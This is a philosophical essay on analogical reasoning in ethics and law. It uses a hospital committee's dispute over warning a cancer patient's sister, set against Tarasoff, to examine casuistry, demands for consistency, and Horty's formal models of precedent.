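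### Bias and the casuists' replies

Critics of casuistry think bias can influence these choices. In a 1994 article, the philosopher Loretta Kopelman argued that bias can affect how people describe cases, which cases and paradigms they select, and how they compare them. In the same volume of the journal, Tom Tomlinson asked whether casuistry had been rehabilitated or was a "repeat offender".

The choice of paradigm in Robert Johnson's case is open to this objection. The medical team compared him with a baby whose parents the same team had overruled. If the doctors had also remembered a child they had given up on but who later went home, they might have been less sure that treatment was futile. Robert's parents could also have objected to the word "futile", because a machine that keeps a child alive does what they want it to do.

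Casuists can answer that when a case is compared with several paradigms, the result depends less on which one somebody happens to remember. They can also insist on long descriptions and on hearing from more people. In the tuberculosis case, Arras wants the views of social workers who know how such patients live. He also reports a dispute in his own hospital over a family's request to wind down a patient's treatment in intensive care, which some staff thought would betray the unit's purpose. His colleague Nancy Dubler suggested that the case was about how to provide hospice care there, and both sides welcomed the new description as a way out. A well-chosen description can therefore end a disagreement as well as start one, though people may welcome it because it lets them avoid the question.

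Casuists can also say that their critics have the same problem, because someone who starts from the principle that doctors should act in a child's best interests still has to decide what those interests are and how to describe the treatment. This is true, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks principles are immune to bias, but it doesn't show that casuists avoid bias themselves.

Sherwin (1999), in *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law*, adds that analogy can correct judges' tendency to give earlier decisions too little weight. She also values that it draws on the work of many judges over time and keeps the law from changing too fast. None of these advantages depends on analogy being a rational way to find the right answer. They make most sense for a large court system. A hospital unit with two or three remembered cases, all decided by the same people, has fewer decisions and fewer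 people's judgment to draw on when correcting its own mistakes.

### Whether shared training settles disputes about values

This view is strongest if shared training leads people to see the same similarities. Sometimes it does, but despite their legal training, the judges in *Safer* disagreed about inherited disease, and Justice Mosk disagreed with the *Tarasoff* majority about a therapist's duty to predict violence.

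Where trained people agree, they may have learned a value along with the facts. Schauer and Spellman point out that most people would find it bizarre, or offensive, to compare Nazis with the civil rights demonstrators of the 1960s. An American lawyer who knows free speech law finds the likeness obvious, because officials had objected to both groups' views and tried to stop them from marching. When a federal court upheld the Nazis' right to march in *Collin v. Smith* (1978), it cited two civil rights cases. The lawyer knows something that other people don't, but part of what she has learned is to disregard what the marchers stand for. Someone who thinks a state should be free to ban Nazi marches is rejecting a value that American law adopted, not failing to perceive a similarity.

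American doctors, similarly, now learn that they must tell patients the truth, and a young doctor may simply see a comforting lie as wrong. Arras notes that this consensus came only after a long conflict between respect for patients' choices and concern for their welfare, and that other countries were still arguing about it in the 1990s. He describes a television documentary about a Japanese cancer ward whose staff, not knowing what to do with a patient who wanted to hear the truth and talked about it with the other patients, sent her for long walks in the hospital gardens. American staff would have perceived her case differently, and each group could have called its own perception the trained one.

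Agreement among specialists can also depend on who takes part. Robert's doctors and nurses agreed about him, but his parents did not. The national commission is better evidence for casuistry, because its members did not share a religion or a philosophy. But they had no need to agree on everything, and we can't tell whether a commission with other members would have reached the same verdicts. Researchers could test this by giving the same cases to two groups, one whose members share a training but not their values, and one whose members share values but not a training.

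If our hospital let only its geneticists decide whether to warn the sister, they might well agree quickly, because they are all used to thinking of a mutation as belonging to a family. The psychiatrist would lose his vote, but his objection would be no better or worse than before, and the patient, who never studied genetics, would still be asking them to keep quiet.

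## Whether a demand for consistency can produce agreement

More training in genetics may not change the psychiatrist's mind about the cancer patient's sister, but the oncologist can try to show him that his own verdicts are inconsistent. He thinks somebody should have warned Tatiana Tarasoff, so the oncologist says he should either agree to warn the sister or name a relevant difference between the two cases. People often argue this way about ethics. The approach is attractive because the oncologist doesn't have to ask him to adopt any of her values. If his verdicts conflict, he has a reason to change one of them whatever he believes about confidentiality.

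### A principle behind the accepted verdict

Bruce Waller, in *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies* (2001), distinguishes this kind of challenge from an ordinary prediction based on similarity. Two friends, Alice and Barbara, share tastes in food, films and poems, so Alice expects Barbara to like her favourite novelist. If Barbara hates the book, Alice is surprised, but Barbara hasn't made a mistake. Alice, a vegetarian, also accuses Barbara of inconsistency for thinking it would be wrong for stronger and cleverer extraterrestrials to eat us but not objecting to eating animals.

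Waller treats the accusation as a deduction:

1. Both people accept the verdict in the source case.
2. The most plausible reason for accepting it is a certain principle.
3. That principle also covers the target case.
4. So consistency requires them to accept the same verdict there.

Waller's main example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion. Thomson imagines that music lovers kidnap you and connect your kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die unless you stay attached for about nine months. Most people think you may disconnect yourself. Waller suggests that they think so because they hold the principle that nobody has to sustain another person's life if she has done nothing to take on that obligation. A woman who is pregnant after a rape has done nothing to take on that obligation, so anyone who holds the principle should accept that she may have an abortion.

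The second line is the difficult one, because logic does not determine which principle belongs there. The oncologist can use the knowledge principle, which covers the sister, and the psychiatrist can use the danger principle, which does not cover her.

Waller accepts that people have to work out the principle, and he shows how using a story by John Martin Fischer. You have arranged to spend nine months alone in a remote mountain cabin. On the first full day, a starving stranger knocks on the door after kidnappers left him in the wilderness to die. You have done nothing to take on an obligation to him, but most people think you must let him in. Waller therefore narrows the principle so that nobody has to let another person *use her body* to stay alive if she has done nothing to take on that obligation. The narrower principle fits the judgments about both the violinist and the stranger, and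 it still covers pregnancy after rape.

But another principle also fits the judgments about the violinist and the stranger. Perhaps you may leave the violinist because nine months attached to him is too great a sacrifice, whereas sharing a cabin is only a nuisance. To separate the two principles, suppose the violinist needs your kidneys for one hour. On Waller's principle you may still leave, but on the other you should probably stay. People who agreed about the violinist and the stranger may well disagree about this case. Waller's method is reflective equilibrium on a small scale, and two people can follow it carefully and end up with different principles.

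### Making the challenge without a principle

Waller was arguing against Trudy Govier, who thinks such comparisons can succeed before anyone has found a principle. Govier (1989), in *Analogies and Missing Premises*, accepts that if two cases deserve the same verdict, some universal claim about them must be true. But she denies that this claim is a premise of the argument, because the person making the comparison often doesn't know what it is.

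One of her examples comes from John Locke. A robber who holds a dagger to my throat and makes me sign over my estate gains no right to it, and Locke thinks an unjust conqueror gains no better title by force. We might add the premise that promises made under force give no rights. But perhaps a defeated aggressor should keep the promises in a peace treaty signed under force. If so, the added premise is false, but Locke's comparison is as good as before. Govier (2002), in *Should a priori analogies be regarded as deductive arguments?*, makes a simpler point in reply to Waller. If the audience has to think hard to find the principle, it can't have been part of the argument they heard.

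In *A Defence of Non-deductive Reconstructions of Analogical Arguments*, Marcello Guarini (2004) supports her view with his experience of teaching Thomson's paper. Before he tells students the story of the violinist, he asks them about various principles, including one on which nobody has to sustain a life that was made dependent on them by force. Some students reject these principles and oppose abortion after rape, then change their minds about abortion when they hear the story. Some of them also come to accept a principle they had rejected, while others still won't endorse any. Waller's claim that an analogy helps people recognize a principle they already hold is hard to believe of students who had just rejected that principle. Guarini's evidence is a teacher's impression rather than an experiment, but it is plausible.

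He also analyses an argument by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, a group of black women sued the company for discrimination in hiring. General Motors had hired many white women and many black men, so the women could not claim discrimination by gender or race alone. They complained that it had hired too few black women. The court dismissed the case because the statute named race and gender as grounds for a claim, but not the two combined. Crenshaw points out that white men who sue for reverse discrimination also rely on a combination, since the company may have hired white women and black men. No court had dismissed a white man's claim for that reason.

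Crenshaw concludes that the courts should have treated the two kinds of claim alike. Her argument doesn't depend on whether they should have allowed both or dismissed both. Guarini imagines two readers, Huey, who would dismiss every combined claim, and Dewey, who would dismiss none. Both can accept Crenshaw's comparison, so they agree on an analogy without agreeing on the verdict in either case. Waller could answer that Huey and Dewey share the principle that courts shouldn't let one group combine race and gender while forbidding another to do so, but this principle adds little to the comparison.

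Crenshaw needs only this limited agreement to show that American courts put black women at a disadvantage, but our committee needs more. Suppose a second patient has an inherited heart condition and also refuses to tell his sister. Both doctors might agree to treat the two sisters alike, which at least rules out favouritism. But the oncologist would then warn both women, and the psychiatrist would warn neither.

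Guarini's own schema contains only the claim that two cases share certain features and should therefore get the same treatment in some respect. The conclusion doesn't follow with certainty, because a difference may outweigh the shared features. He thinks this is an advantage, since comparisons vary in strength. For instance, the violinist would know everything you did for nine months, an invasion of privacy that a fetus cannot commit. This difference weakens the comparison but doesn't necessarily defeat it.

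But Guarini leaves open how people judge similarity and how they could judge it better. Walton (2010), in *Similarity, precedent and argument from analogy*, considers a schema that includes the word "relevant" and then has to ask what that word means.

Waller is more convincing about how people should approach that question. Suppose someone objects that a fetus is biologically related to the woman, while the violinist is not related to you. Waller thinks people who disagree about whether this matters will just repeat their intuitions more firmly unless they ask *why* you may disconnect yourself from the violinist. So the oncologist can make her challenge without a principle, but once the psychiatrist names a difference, both need to explain why the verdict in *Tarasoff* was right.

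She might try adding more cases instead. Botting (2018), in *The Cumulative Force of Analogies*, thinks most objections to deductive readings of analogy are mistaken, but he takes one seriously: further analogous cases seem to make an argument stronger, which they shouldn't if a single principle already entails the verdict. Whether more cases would help our doctors agree depends on which cases they are, since a hundred more patients like the man with tuberculosis would not make the psychiatrist any more willing to warn the sister.

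### When two reactions conflict

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar focus more on how a person thinks when faced with a demand for consistency, a process they call *moral consistency reasoning*. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo 2019) explains it with their example from the Second World War.

Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door. They began to nurse him, but the mother feared the Nazis would murder them all if they found him. She reluctantly said the family should give him up. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. The thought of that family handing Marius over repelled her, and she could see no morally relevant difference between the two young men. The family decided to do all they could to rescue Jan.

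Campbell and Kumar say that two reactions to different cases are *practically inconsistent* when they would lead to incompatible actions if the cases were the same. The mother could have given up Jan and wanted another family to protect Marius without contradicting herself. Her reactions conflicted because she could find nothing to justify treating the two cases differently.

Paulo illustrates the steps with the philosopher Peter Singer's argument about famine. Most people feel that they must save a child from drowning in a nearby pond, even if it ruins a new suit, but many feel no duty to give up luxuries to save a starving child abroad. On reflection they notice that the cases are similar and look for a difference, such as distance. They then consult their feelings about whether distance matters in itself. If they feel that it doesn't, the inconsistency begins to trouble them, and they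 either revise whichever reaction is harder to defend or look for another difference. Someone might say that many other people could help the starving child. Singer responded by adding idle bystanders to the pond case. If you must still wade in, then other possible rescuers don't remove your duty.

There is some evidence that people lose confidence in a moral principle when they dislike what it implies in a single case. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, describe a 2015 study in which participants tended to agree strongly that in life-or-death situations one should do whatever saves the most lives. They became less confident after reading about a doctor who kills one person to give his organs to five patients. But the participants may well have shared a dislike of killing for organs from the start, and the study doesn't show that such a case would produce agreement among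 people who react to it differently.

Paulo accepts much of this account, but he objects that comparing two cases "requires an independent understanding" of which features are relevant. Campbell and Kumar let people's reactions settle this, at least provisionally. Someone who feels that distance matters will feel no inconsistency in treating the pond and the famine differently. Paulo also notes that Marius's question worked because the family could see Jan as one of their own. People who regarded him as an outsider might have felt they owed him less than they owed Marius. Paulo replies that we could then ask them whether an outsider really deserves less. We could, but their answer may rest on the same feelings.

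A doctor can also be torn without being inconsistent. Paulo discusses the student who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother or join the Free French. The student had good reasons for each and could not do both, but he had not judged two similar cases differently. A doctor who wants to protect both the patient's privacy and the sister's safety is in much the same position, and accusing her of inconsistency won't help her choose.

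### Three replies to the challenge

The psychiatrist can answer the oncologist in three ways. One is to change his verdict about the sister and agree to warn her, which is what the oncologist wants.

The psychiatrist can also give up the old verdict and say that Poddar's psychologist should have kept quiet about Tatiana. In Waller's example, Barbara could answer that stronger and cleverer beings would have a right to eat us. Marius's mother could have said that the family in Oslo should hand over her son. Few people would want to hold these views, but they would be consistent. The oncologist therefore takes a risk when she insists that the two cases are alike. If she convinces the psychiatrist, and he is surer that the cancer patient's privacy should be protected than that Tatiana should have been warned, the two doctors will agree on less than before.

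His third option is to cite a difference, which by itself is easy. He says that Poddar was dangerous and the cancer patient is not. The oncologist says that this is irrelevant, because both women needed the information. He replies that it is relevant, because a man who endangers nobody keeps his right to confidentiality. If each of them may use a private standard of relevance, both are consistent, and a demand for consistency cannot settle their disagreement.

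Rules about how to distinguish a case don't make it much harder to do so. Paulo cites two from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A judge may narrow the old rule only by adding a condition to it, and the narrower rule must still justify the old decision. The psychiatrist satisfies both if he says that a therapist must warn people whom her own patient endangers. He would also satisfy both if he said that the duty applies only in California. We dismiss the limit to California because nobody believes that it matters morally, but the psychiatrist sincerely believes that the limit to a therapist's own patients does.

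### Trying the difference on other cases

A difference between two cases is harder to defend when the person who cites it must also apply it to other cases. If the psychiatrist says that the patient's harmlessness is enough to remove the duty to warn, he must accept that there is no such duty for any harmless patient. The oncologist can then look for a harmless patient whose silence the psychiatrist would not respect.

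One test case is the invented version of *Tarasoff* in which Poddar's friend was planning the murder, but the psychiatrist might say that murder plots are a special case. Suppose instead that a man comes to the hospital with a headache, and a blood test shows carbon monoxide poisoning. He has been sleeping in his sister's house while she is away, and her boiler must be leaking. She comes home tonight, but he forbids the doctor to tell her because he wasn't supposed to be there. He did nothing to the boiler, so if a patient's harmlessness is enough to remove the duty to warn, the doctor has no duty to tell the sister about the leak before she goes to bed.

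The psychiatrist will probably dislike this result, and may drop the difference he proposed or replace it with a better one. He can say, for example, that the boiler threatens the sister from outside, whereas the cancer patient's sister already carries whatever mutation she has. The oncologist then needs a case in which the danger is already inside someone. In one such case, a man is in hospital after eating poisonous mushrooms that his sister picked and ate with him. She still feels well and prompt treatment could save her, but he doesn't want the doctor to call her because they have quarrelled.

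If the psychiatrist would call her too, he may say that the cancer case differs because the condition is inherited, and that information about what a patient inherited is private in a way that information about what he ate is not. The next case tests that distinction. A patient has an inherited condition that makes a common anaesthetic gas dangerous. His sister may share it, and surgeons will give her that gas tomorrow unless someone tells her.

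The table shows which features favouring a warning each case has. The cancer patient's sister is twenty, and her risk is still many years away.

| Case | Patient is the source of danger | Danger is still outside her | Harm may come soon | Condition is not inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tarasoff* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaking boiler | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisonous mushrooms | No | No | Yes | Yes |
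| Anaesthetic gas | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Inherited cancer | No | No | No | No |

Suppose the psychiatrist would warn the sister in all three invented cases. Of the four differences he could cite, only the remoteness of the harm then clearly separates the cancer case from cases in which he thinks the doctor must speak. If he relies on it, he should agree to a warning when the cancer patient's sister is forty and may already have a tumour. The doctors would still disagree about a sister of twenty, but they would agree about many real patients without either having to change their general opinion of confidentiality.

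The test can change the psychiatrist's mind because he was surer about the boiler than about the difference he cited. He had treated harmlessness as decisive when thinking about patients for whom it gave the answer he liked. People often reason this way without being dishonest.

But he may stop at the anaesthetic. He may say that a man's genes are his own business, and that the doctor should plead with him until the last minute but must stay silent if he still refuses. If he says the same about every inherited condition, and would say it even if his own life depended on someone else's test result, he is consistent. The oncologist has learned that he ranks control over genetic information above a serious risk to a relative's life. She can still argue that this ranking is wrong, but she can no longer accuse him of applying it inconsistently.

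He may also take a position between these two, keeping his difference even though he dislikes its result in the anaesthetic case. Every moral view has some unwelcome consequences, and one of them doesn't refute it. Or he may say that harmlessness matters only when the harm is also distant. Paulo warns against assuming that a reason works the same way in every context, so the oncologist can't dismiss this as a trick. But she can ask him to state the combined condition, and then look for cases that meet it. If the psychiatrist produces a new condition each time, and uses them only to avoid warning this sister, she has grounds for thinking that he chose the verdict first.

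Paulo proposes that people draw a tentative rule from each case they settle and use it in later ones. If a committee wrote down the difference the psychiatrist drew, he would find it harder to forget when a less sympathetic patient arrived. He could still reinterpret the rule, but he would have to do so in front of colleagues who remembered why they adopted it.

The oncologist should also be careful about the order in which she presents the cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* notes that arbitrary changes, such as the order of presentation, affect people's judgments about hypothetical cases, even those of professional philosophers. Someone who has just agreed to save three sisters may agree to warn a fourth only because of the earlier answer. To check for this, the oncologist could present the anaesthetic case first to another colleague, or ask the psychiatrist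 again next week.

A demand for consistency is more likely to produce agreement if the person facing it doesn't feel that it is a trap. Kumar and May describe Megan Phelps-Roper, who left the Westboro Baptist Church, notorious for its attacks on gay people, in 2012 after people she had befriended on Twitter convinced her that its teaching was inconsistent. She says that she might never have changed her mind without their arguments, but that their friendliness let her lower her guard. Doctors who respect each other are likewise more likely to admit that an example is awkward for their position than doctors who are trying to win a vote.

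The psychiatrist can test the oncologist in the same way. The oncologist says that the sister's need for life-saving information is enough to create a duty to warn, even if the patient is harmless. Suppose another patient's sister has told her whole family that she never wants to hear about inherited diseases. The information could still save her life, so on the oncologist's account the doctor must tell her. If the oncologist would rather respect this woman's wish, she has to add the condition that the relative is willing to know. Nobody on the committee knows whether the cancer patient's sister is willing, and it is difficult to ask her without giving the secret away.

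## How far a shared set of precedents binds a new decision

The oncologist and the psychiatrist have been arguing about which features of *Tarasoff* matter. Suppose they now agree on every feature that counts for or against a duty to warn, and on which of these features each case has. People often disagree about whether a feature is present, but we can leave that aside for now. The doctors still have to work out what *Tarasoff* requires them to do about the cancer patient's sister. Philosophers and computer scientists have built exact models to answer questions of this kind.

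In these models a *factor* is a feature of a case that counts as a reason for one side. The doctors' list has six:

| Factor | Side it favours | *Tarasoff* | Inherited cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| H: serious harm | Duty to warn | Yes | Yes |
| P: identifiable person | Duty to warn | Yes | Yes |
| W: useful warning | Duty to warn | Yes | Yes |
| D: patient is the source of the danger | Duty to warn | Yes | No |
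| C: confidentiality | No duty | Yes | Yes |
| N: relative's interest in not knowing | No duty | No | Yes |

The last factor is on the list because the sister may not want to know, whereas Tatiana Tarasoff had no comparable interest in not hearing that someone planned to kill her. In a second version of the cancer case, the sister has told the clinic that she wants to know about any disease in the family, so N drops out and everything else stays the same.

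The models allow only two verdicts, which here are that the professional must warn and that she need not. (We can ignore the other forms that reasonable care might take.)

### When the new case is at least as strong

The simpler of the two main models is the *result model*, which takes no account of the reasons a court gave. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, defines it by comparing the strength of two cases. A precedent requires the same verdict in a new case if two conditions hold:

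1. The new case has every factor that favoured the winning side in the precedent.
2. The new case has no factor favouring the losing side that the precedent lacked.

For example, suppose a patient has threatened an identifiable woman, as Poddar did, but has also given his therapist permission to repeat anything he says. All four factors for a warning are present, and the patient has waived confidentiality. Someone who accepts *Tarasoff* can hardly deny that this therapist must warn the woman, since the argument for warning her is the same and the argument against it is weaker.

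The cancer case fails the first condition because the patient is not the source of the danger, and the second because the sister may not want to know. The second version of the case still fails the first condition. On the result model, then, *Tarasoff* does not require a warning in either version.

The result model may seem too lenient on the psychiatrist. Even if the California judges had written that Poddar's dangerousness made no difference to their decision, the model would still let the psychiatrist rely on the absence of dangerousness in the cancer case, because all that matters under the model is that Poddar was in fact dangerous.

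### A decision on the balance of reasons

The legal philosopher Grant Lamond gives the court's own reasons a larger role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view as an alternative to the view that a precedent lays down a rule and the view that it applies an underlying principle. Lamond thinks that the deciding court weighs the reasons on both sides of the case, and that later courts must treat the result as correct. The court's stated reason for its verdict identifies the factors it thought decisive, and the verdict implies that nothing else in the case defeated them.

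In the encyclopedia's example, a trustee wrongly gives away property that he holds for somebody else, and the recipient accepts it in good faith. The court orders her to return it because it was trust property, the trustee transferred it in breach of trust, and she did not pay for it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing and acted in good faith, but she has since used the property as security for a loan. The later court may decide that this reliance makes a difference and let her keep the property. But it may not give her good faith as the reason, because the first recipient also acted in good faith and lost, so the court would be implying that the first decision was wrong.

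If the first court had laid down a strict rule that anyone who receives trust property as a gift must return it, the rule would cover the second recipient, and her loan would be irrelevant. Lamond's account explains more naturally why judges may *distinguish* her case. On that account, the first court's reason still counts in favor of returning the property, but the court weighed it only against the factors present in the first case.

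The account works less well for judges who think the balance of reasons never supported the precedent. They may be tempted to use any difference to avoid following it, such as the new case being about land rather than shares. The encyclopedia suggests that such a judge should ask whether the difference gives a better argument against the old verdict than the old facts alone did. If land raises no special considerations, she has to follow the precedent. The test is sensible, but it assumes that she can compare reasons from the standpoint of a decision she rejects, and the encyclopedia notes that Alexander doubts whether judges can generally do that.

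### Ranking the recorded reason

In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, Horty (2011) set out to explain how earlier decisions can constrain later courts and still leave them some freedom. He drew on Lamond's view to develop the *reason model*, in which each precedent gives the reason for its verdict priority over the opposing factors in that case.

In this model a precedent consists of the factors present, the verdict, and the *recorded reason*, which is the set of factors the court relied on. The recorded reason may leave out some of the factors that favoured the winner. The ranking works like this:

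1. The recorded reason outranks every combination of the losing side's factors that were present in the precedent.
2. Any reason that contains the whole recorded reason and adds further factors for the same side outranks them as well.
3. A later court also has to give a reason, made up of factors present in its own case, and its decision creates rankings in the same way.
4. The later court may not make a decision whose rankings reverse one that already exists.
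5. If every possible decision for one side would do that, the court must decide for the other side.

Mullins illustrates this with an airline that refuses to carry a passenger's crocodile. The passenger claims discrimination and points out that the animal was on a leash or in a cage. The court decides for the airline because the animal was a risk to safety or hygiene, and so ranks risk above restraint. A second passenger has a dog that is also restrained and a risk, but it is her assistance animal. The court may not decide for her on the ground that the dog was restrained, since that would rank restraint above risk, but it may do so on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, because no earlier decision has ranked that factor against any other.

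On the result model, too, the court may decide for the dog's owner, because her case has a factor in its favour that the crocodile owner's case lacked. But the reason model also restricts what the judges can write in their opinion, which may matter a good deal in later cases involving passengers with leashed animals.

### The cancer case under two recorded reasons

To apply the reason model to the cancer case, we need to know what reason the California court recorded. The reason was H, P and W on the wider reading of its opinion, which corresponds roughly to the knowledge principle. The narrower reading, which corresponds to the danger principle, adds D to the reason. Confidentiality was the only opposing factor.

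If we write "<" for "ranks below", the wider reading gives

{C} < {H, P, W}

*Tarasoff* allows the doctors to decide either way on whether they have a duty to warn the cancer patient's sister. If they find no duty, they may not give confidentiality alone as their reason, because that would rank {H, P, W} below {C} and reverse the ranking from *Tarasoff*. They may instead cite the sister's interest in not knowing, either alone or together with confidentiality. This ranks {H, P, W} below {N} or below {C, N}, which is permitted because *Tarasoff* does not rank N. They may also find a duty, which ranks {C, N} below {H, P, W}.

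In the second version, the sister wants to know, so confidentiality is the only factor left against a duty to warn. The three factors that still favor a duty already outweighed confidentiality in an earlier case. The doctors must therefore find a duty to warn, even though the patient has endangered nobody.

The narrower reading gives a weaker ranking:

{C} < {H, P, W, D}

Only reasons that include a dangerous patient now outrank confidentiality. If the doctors find no duty in the second version, they commit themselves to the following order:

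{H, P, W} < {C} < {H, P, W, D}

This is consistent, and the psychiatrist has believed it all along. A finding of no duty is also allowed in the original version, where the sister's interest in not knowing strengthens the argument for it.

| Recorded reason in *Tarasoff* | Sister may not want to know | Sister wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| H, P, W | Either verdict, but confidentiality alone can't justify "no duty" | Duty to warn |
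| H, P, W, D | Either verdict | Either verdict |

The narrower reading includes every factor that favoured a warning. When a recorded reason includes every factor that favoured the verdict, the reason model restricts later verdicts no more than the result model does. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) accordingly treats the result model as a special kind of reason model. A court that lists more factors in its reason binds later courts less, because fewer new cases will have all of them.

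The doctors can use the model to work out exactly what follows from each reading, but not which reading is right, because they have to supply the recorded reason themselves. The model therefore doesn't resolve the sceptics' objection that no one can identify a verdict's rationale from the verdict alone. It applies where a court has stated its reason clearly, or where people have agreed on what the reason was.

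The results also depend on treating each factor as either present or absent. A murder within weeks and a raised risk of cancer in twenty years both count as serious harm, and the model doesn't distinguish between them. If the psychiatrist thinks the remoteness of the cancer matters, he has to add it as a further factor against a duty. *Tarasoff* had no such factor, so both verdicts would be open again in the second version, whichever reason the court recorded. Later work lets factors come in degrees, but somebody still has to decide how much remoteness is enough to change the verdict.

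### Distinguishing a precedent and rereading it

The psychiatrist has two ways to avoid a duty to warn, and the reason model treats them quite differently.

He can say that the sister may not want to know. This is ordinary distinguishing, because he accepts that the three factors outweigh confidentiality and adds a consideration that they did not have to outweigh in *Tarasoff*. Common-law lawyers say that a court must either follow a binding precedent or distinguish it. In Mullins's presentation, a court may decline to follow the precedent only if its reason includes at least one opposing factor that the precedent lacked.

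Or he can say that the cancer patient is harmless. On the wider reading of *Tarasoff*, this doesn't distinguish the case, because danger was never part of the recorded reason. To use this difference, he has to revise that reason so that the duty depended on Poddar's dangerousness, which the court didn't rely on. Mullins calls this *restrictive reinterpretation* and assumes that real courts do it.

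This kind of rereading is a problem for the reason model. If later courts may always add to a recorded reason any factor that was present and favoured the winner, they can keep adding until the reason includes every such factor. The reason model then becomes equivalent to the result model, and the first court's stated reasons no longer bind later courts.

Mullins defends the model with some qualifications. He thinks we should regard restrictive reinterpretation as a limited kind of overruling, which needs a different justification from distinguishing. He also looks for practical limits on when courts may do it. This seems right for our committee. If its own members agreed last year on a policy that left out the patient's dangerousness, a member who now wants to add it is asking them to change the policy. The member may have good grounds, but should not present the change as a discovery about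 what they had already decided.

The line between the two moves is less firm than it looks, however. The psychiatrist could propose "the patient is harmless" as a separate factor that counts against a duty. The cancer case would then have an opposing factor that *Tarasoff* lacked, and he could distinguish it without changing the recorded reason. The oncologist would refuse to add this factor because she thinks harmlessness gives the patient no additional claim to confidentiality. The doctors had already settled part of their disagreement in her favour when they agreed at the start on six factors that did not include harmlessness.

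Horty proves in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that the reason model is equivalent to a more familiar picture, in which courts lay down rules and later courts add exceptions. If the rule is that a professional must warn when the harm is serious, the person identifiable and the warning useful, the doctors may add "unless the person has an interest in not knowing", because the amended rule still requires a warning in *Tarasoff*. They may not add "unless the patient is entitled to confidentiality", because Tatiana's case would then fall under the exception. The rankings allow and forbid the same decisions.

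### What each new decision adds

Suppose the committee finds no duty in the original cancer case and gives the sister's interest in not knowing as its only reason. It has then ranked {H, P, W} below {N}.

The following month, a patient with the same disease says that the doctor may tell anyone she likes, but his sister has asked never to hear about inherited illness. H, P and W favor a duty, and only N counts against it. To find a duty, the committee would have to rank N below some or all of those three factors. It has just ranked N above them, so it must find no duty. If its earlier reason had been confidentiality and the interest in not knowing, it could decide either way, because it would have said only that the two together were enough.

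There is another reason to prefer the longer formulation. On the wider reading, *Tarasoff* ranks confidentiality below the three factors, and the committee has now ranked those factors below the interest in not knowing. Together, these rankings suggest that a relative's interest in not knowing matters more than a patient's confidentiality, which few doctors would want to say. The model doesn't yield this conclusion because it only checks whether one ranking directly reverses another, but a careful committee should probably draw it.

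Suppose a second hospital's committee also accepts *Tarasoff* on the wider reading but finds that there is a duty in the original cancer case, and so ranks {C, N} below {H, P, W}. When the next patient with the same six answers arrives, the first hospital must find no duty and the second must find one. Neither has made an error or departed from the precedent they share, because that precedent left each free to decide the original case either way. Each is now bound by its own decision in that case.

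Horty regards this gradual accumulation as the point of the practice. He thinks courts are best understood as building a shared ranking of reasons piece by piece, as cases happen to come before them. The publisher's description of his book, *The Logic of Precedent* (Horty 2025), again emphasizes both constraint and the freedom to address new situations creatively. On our committee, the oncologist might have the deciding voice in one case and the psychiatrist in another. After ten cases they would share a ranking that neither would have written alone, and each would have to respect the parts that came from the other.

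This is an attractive way for people with different values to live together. But each of them has to accept decisions they think are mistaken, and the model doesn't supply a reason to do so. Judges have a reason, because the law requires them to accept such decisions. Members of a hospital committee might accept them for the sake of fairness between patients, or just to keep working together. But someone who thinks a decision was seriously wrong could reasonably find neither reason sufficient.

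### When precedents conflict

Real collections of cases contain contradictions, which the original reason model cannot handle. The model allows a decision only if the whole collection is consistent afterwards. If the collection is already inconsistent, no new decision can make it consistent, so the model would not allow the court to decide anything.

The result model has the opposite problem, because precedents can require a court to decide the same case both ways. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one plaintiff wins and the next loses, despite having more factors on her side and fewer against her. A third case can then be at least as strong for the plaintiff as the first and at least as strong for the defendant as the second, so the first precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff and the second requires one for the defendant.

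In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022), Canavotto develops Horty's suggestion that courts should add no new inconsistency, even when existing precedents conflict. She proves that this requirement never gives a court contradictory duties. In any new case, the court either must decide for one particular side or may decide for either.

She also uses two kinds of precedent to determine which decisions the court may make. A *defeater* of a proposed decision is a precedent for the other side in which the proposed reason was present but was outweighed by a reason that is also present in the new case. A *supporter* is a precedent for the same side that rested on the proposed reason or on part of it, and in which all the opposing factors of the new case were present. The court may make any decision except one that has a defeater and no supporter.

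Canavotto's example concerns people who move abroad and ask their home country to change where they pay income tax. Mr. A had a permanent job in the new country but lost because he had spent only one month there. Mrs. B had also spent only one month there but won because she had a permanent job. These decisions contradict each other. Mr. C also has a permanent job abroad and has spent one month there, but he still owns a house at home, which counts against him. The decision against Mr. A defeats his claim, and the decision for Mrs. B doesn't support it because she had no house at home. So Mr. C must lose, even though the precedents conflict.

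The same method works for our committee. Suppose it once considered the man with the inherited heart condition, whose sister wanted to know about any family disease. Nobody at the meeting remembered *Tarasoff*, and the members found no duty because of confidentiality. They ranked {H, P, W} below {C}, which is the reverse of *Tarasoff* on the wider reading. Three new patients then arrive:

| New patient | Factors for a duty | Factors against | What the committee may decide |
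|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, and the sister wants to know | H, P, W | C | Either verdict |
| Harmless, and the sister may not want to know | H, P, W | C, N | No duty |
| Dangerous, like Poddar | H, P, W, D | C | Duty to warn |

For the first patient, each verdict has one precedent for it and one against it. For the second, the heart case defeats any argument for a duty, and *Tarasoff* cannot support a duty because Tatiana had no interest in not knowing. For the third, *Tarasoff* defeats the argument from confidentiality, and the heart case cannot support that argument because the man with the heart condition was harmless. One careless meeting has therefore changed the answer for the second patient, whose case *Tarasoff* alone left open.

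On the narrower reading of *Tarasoff*, the two precedents don't conflict. The court ranked confidentiality below a reason that included the patient being dangerous, and the heart patient wasn't dangerous. The doctors may therefore disagree about whether their own records contain a contradiction, even before they try to resolve it.

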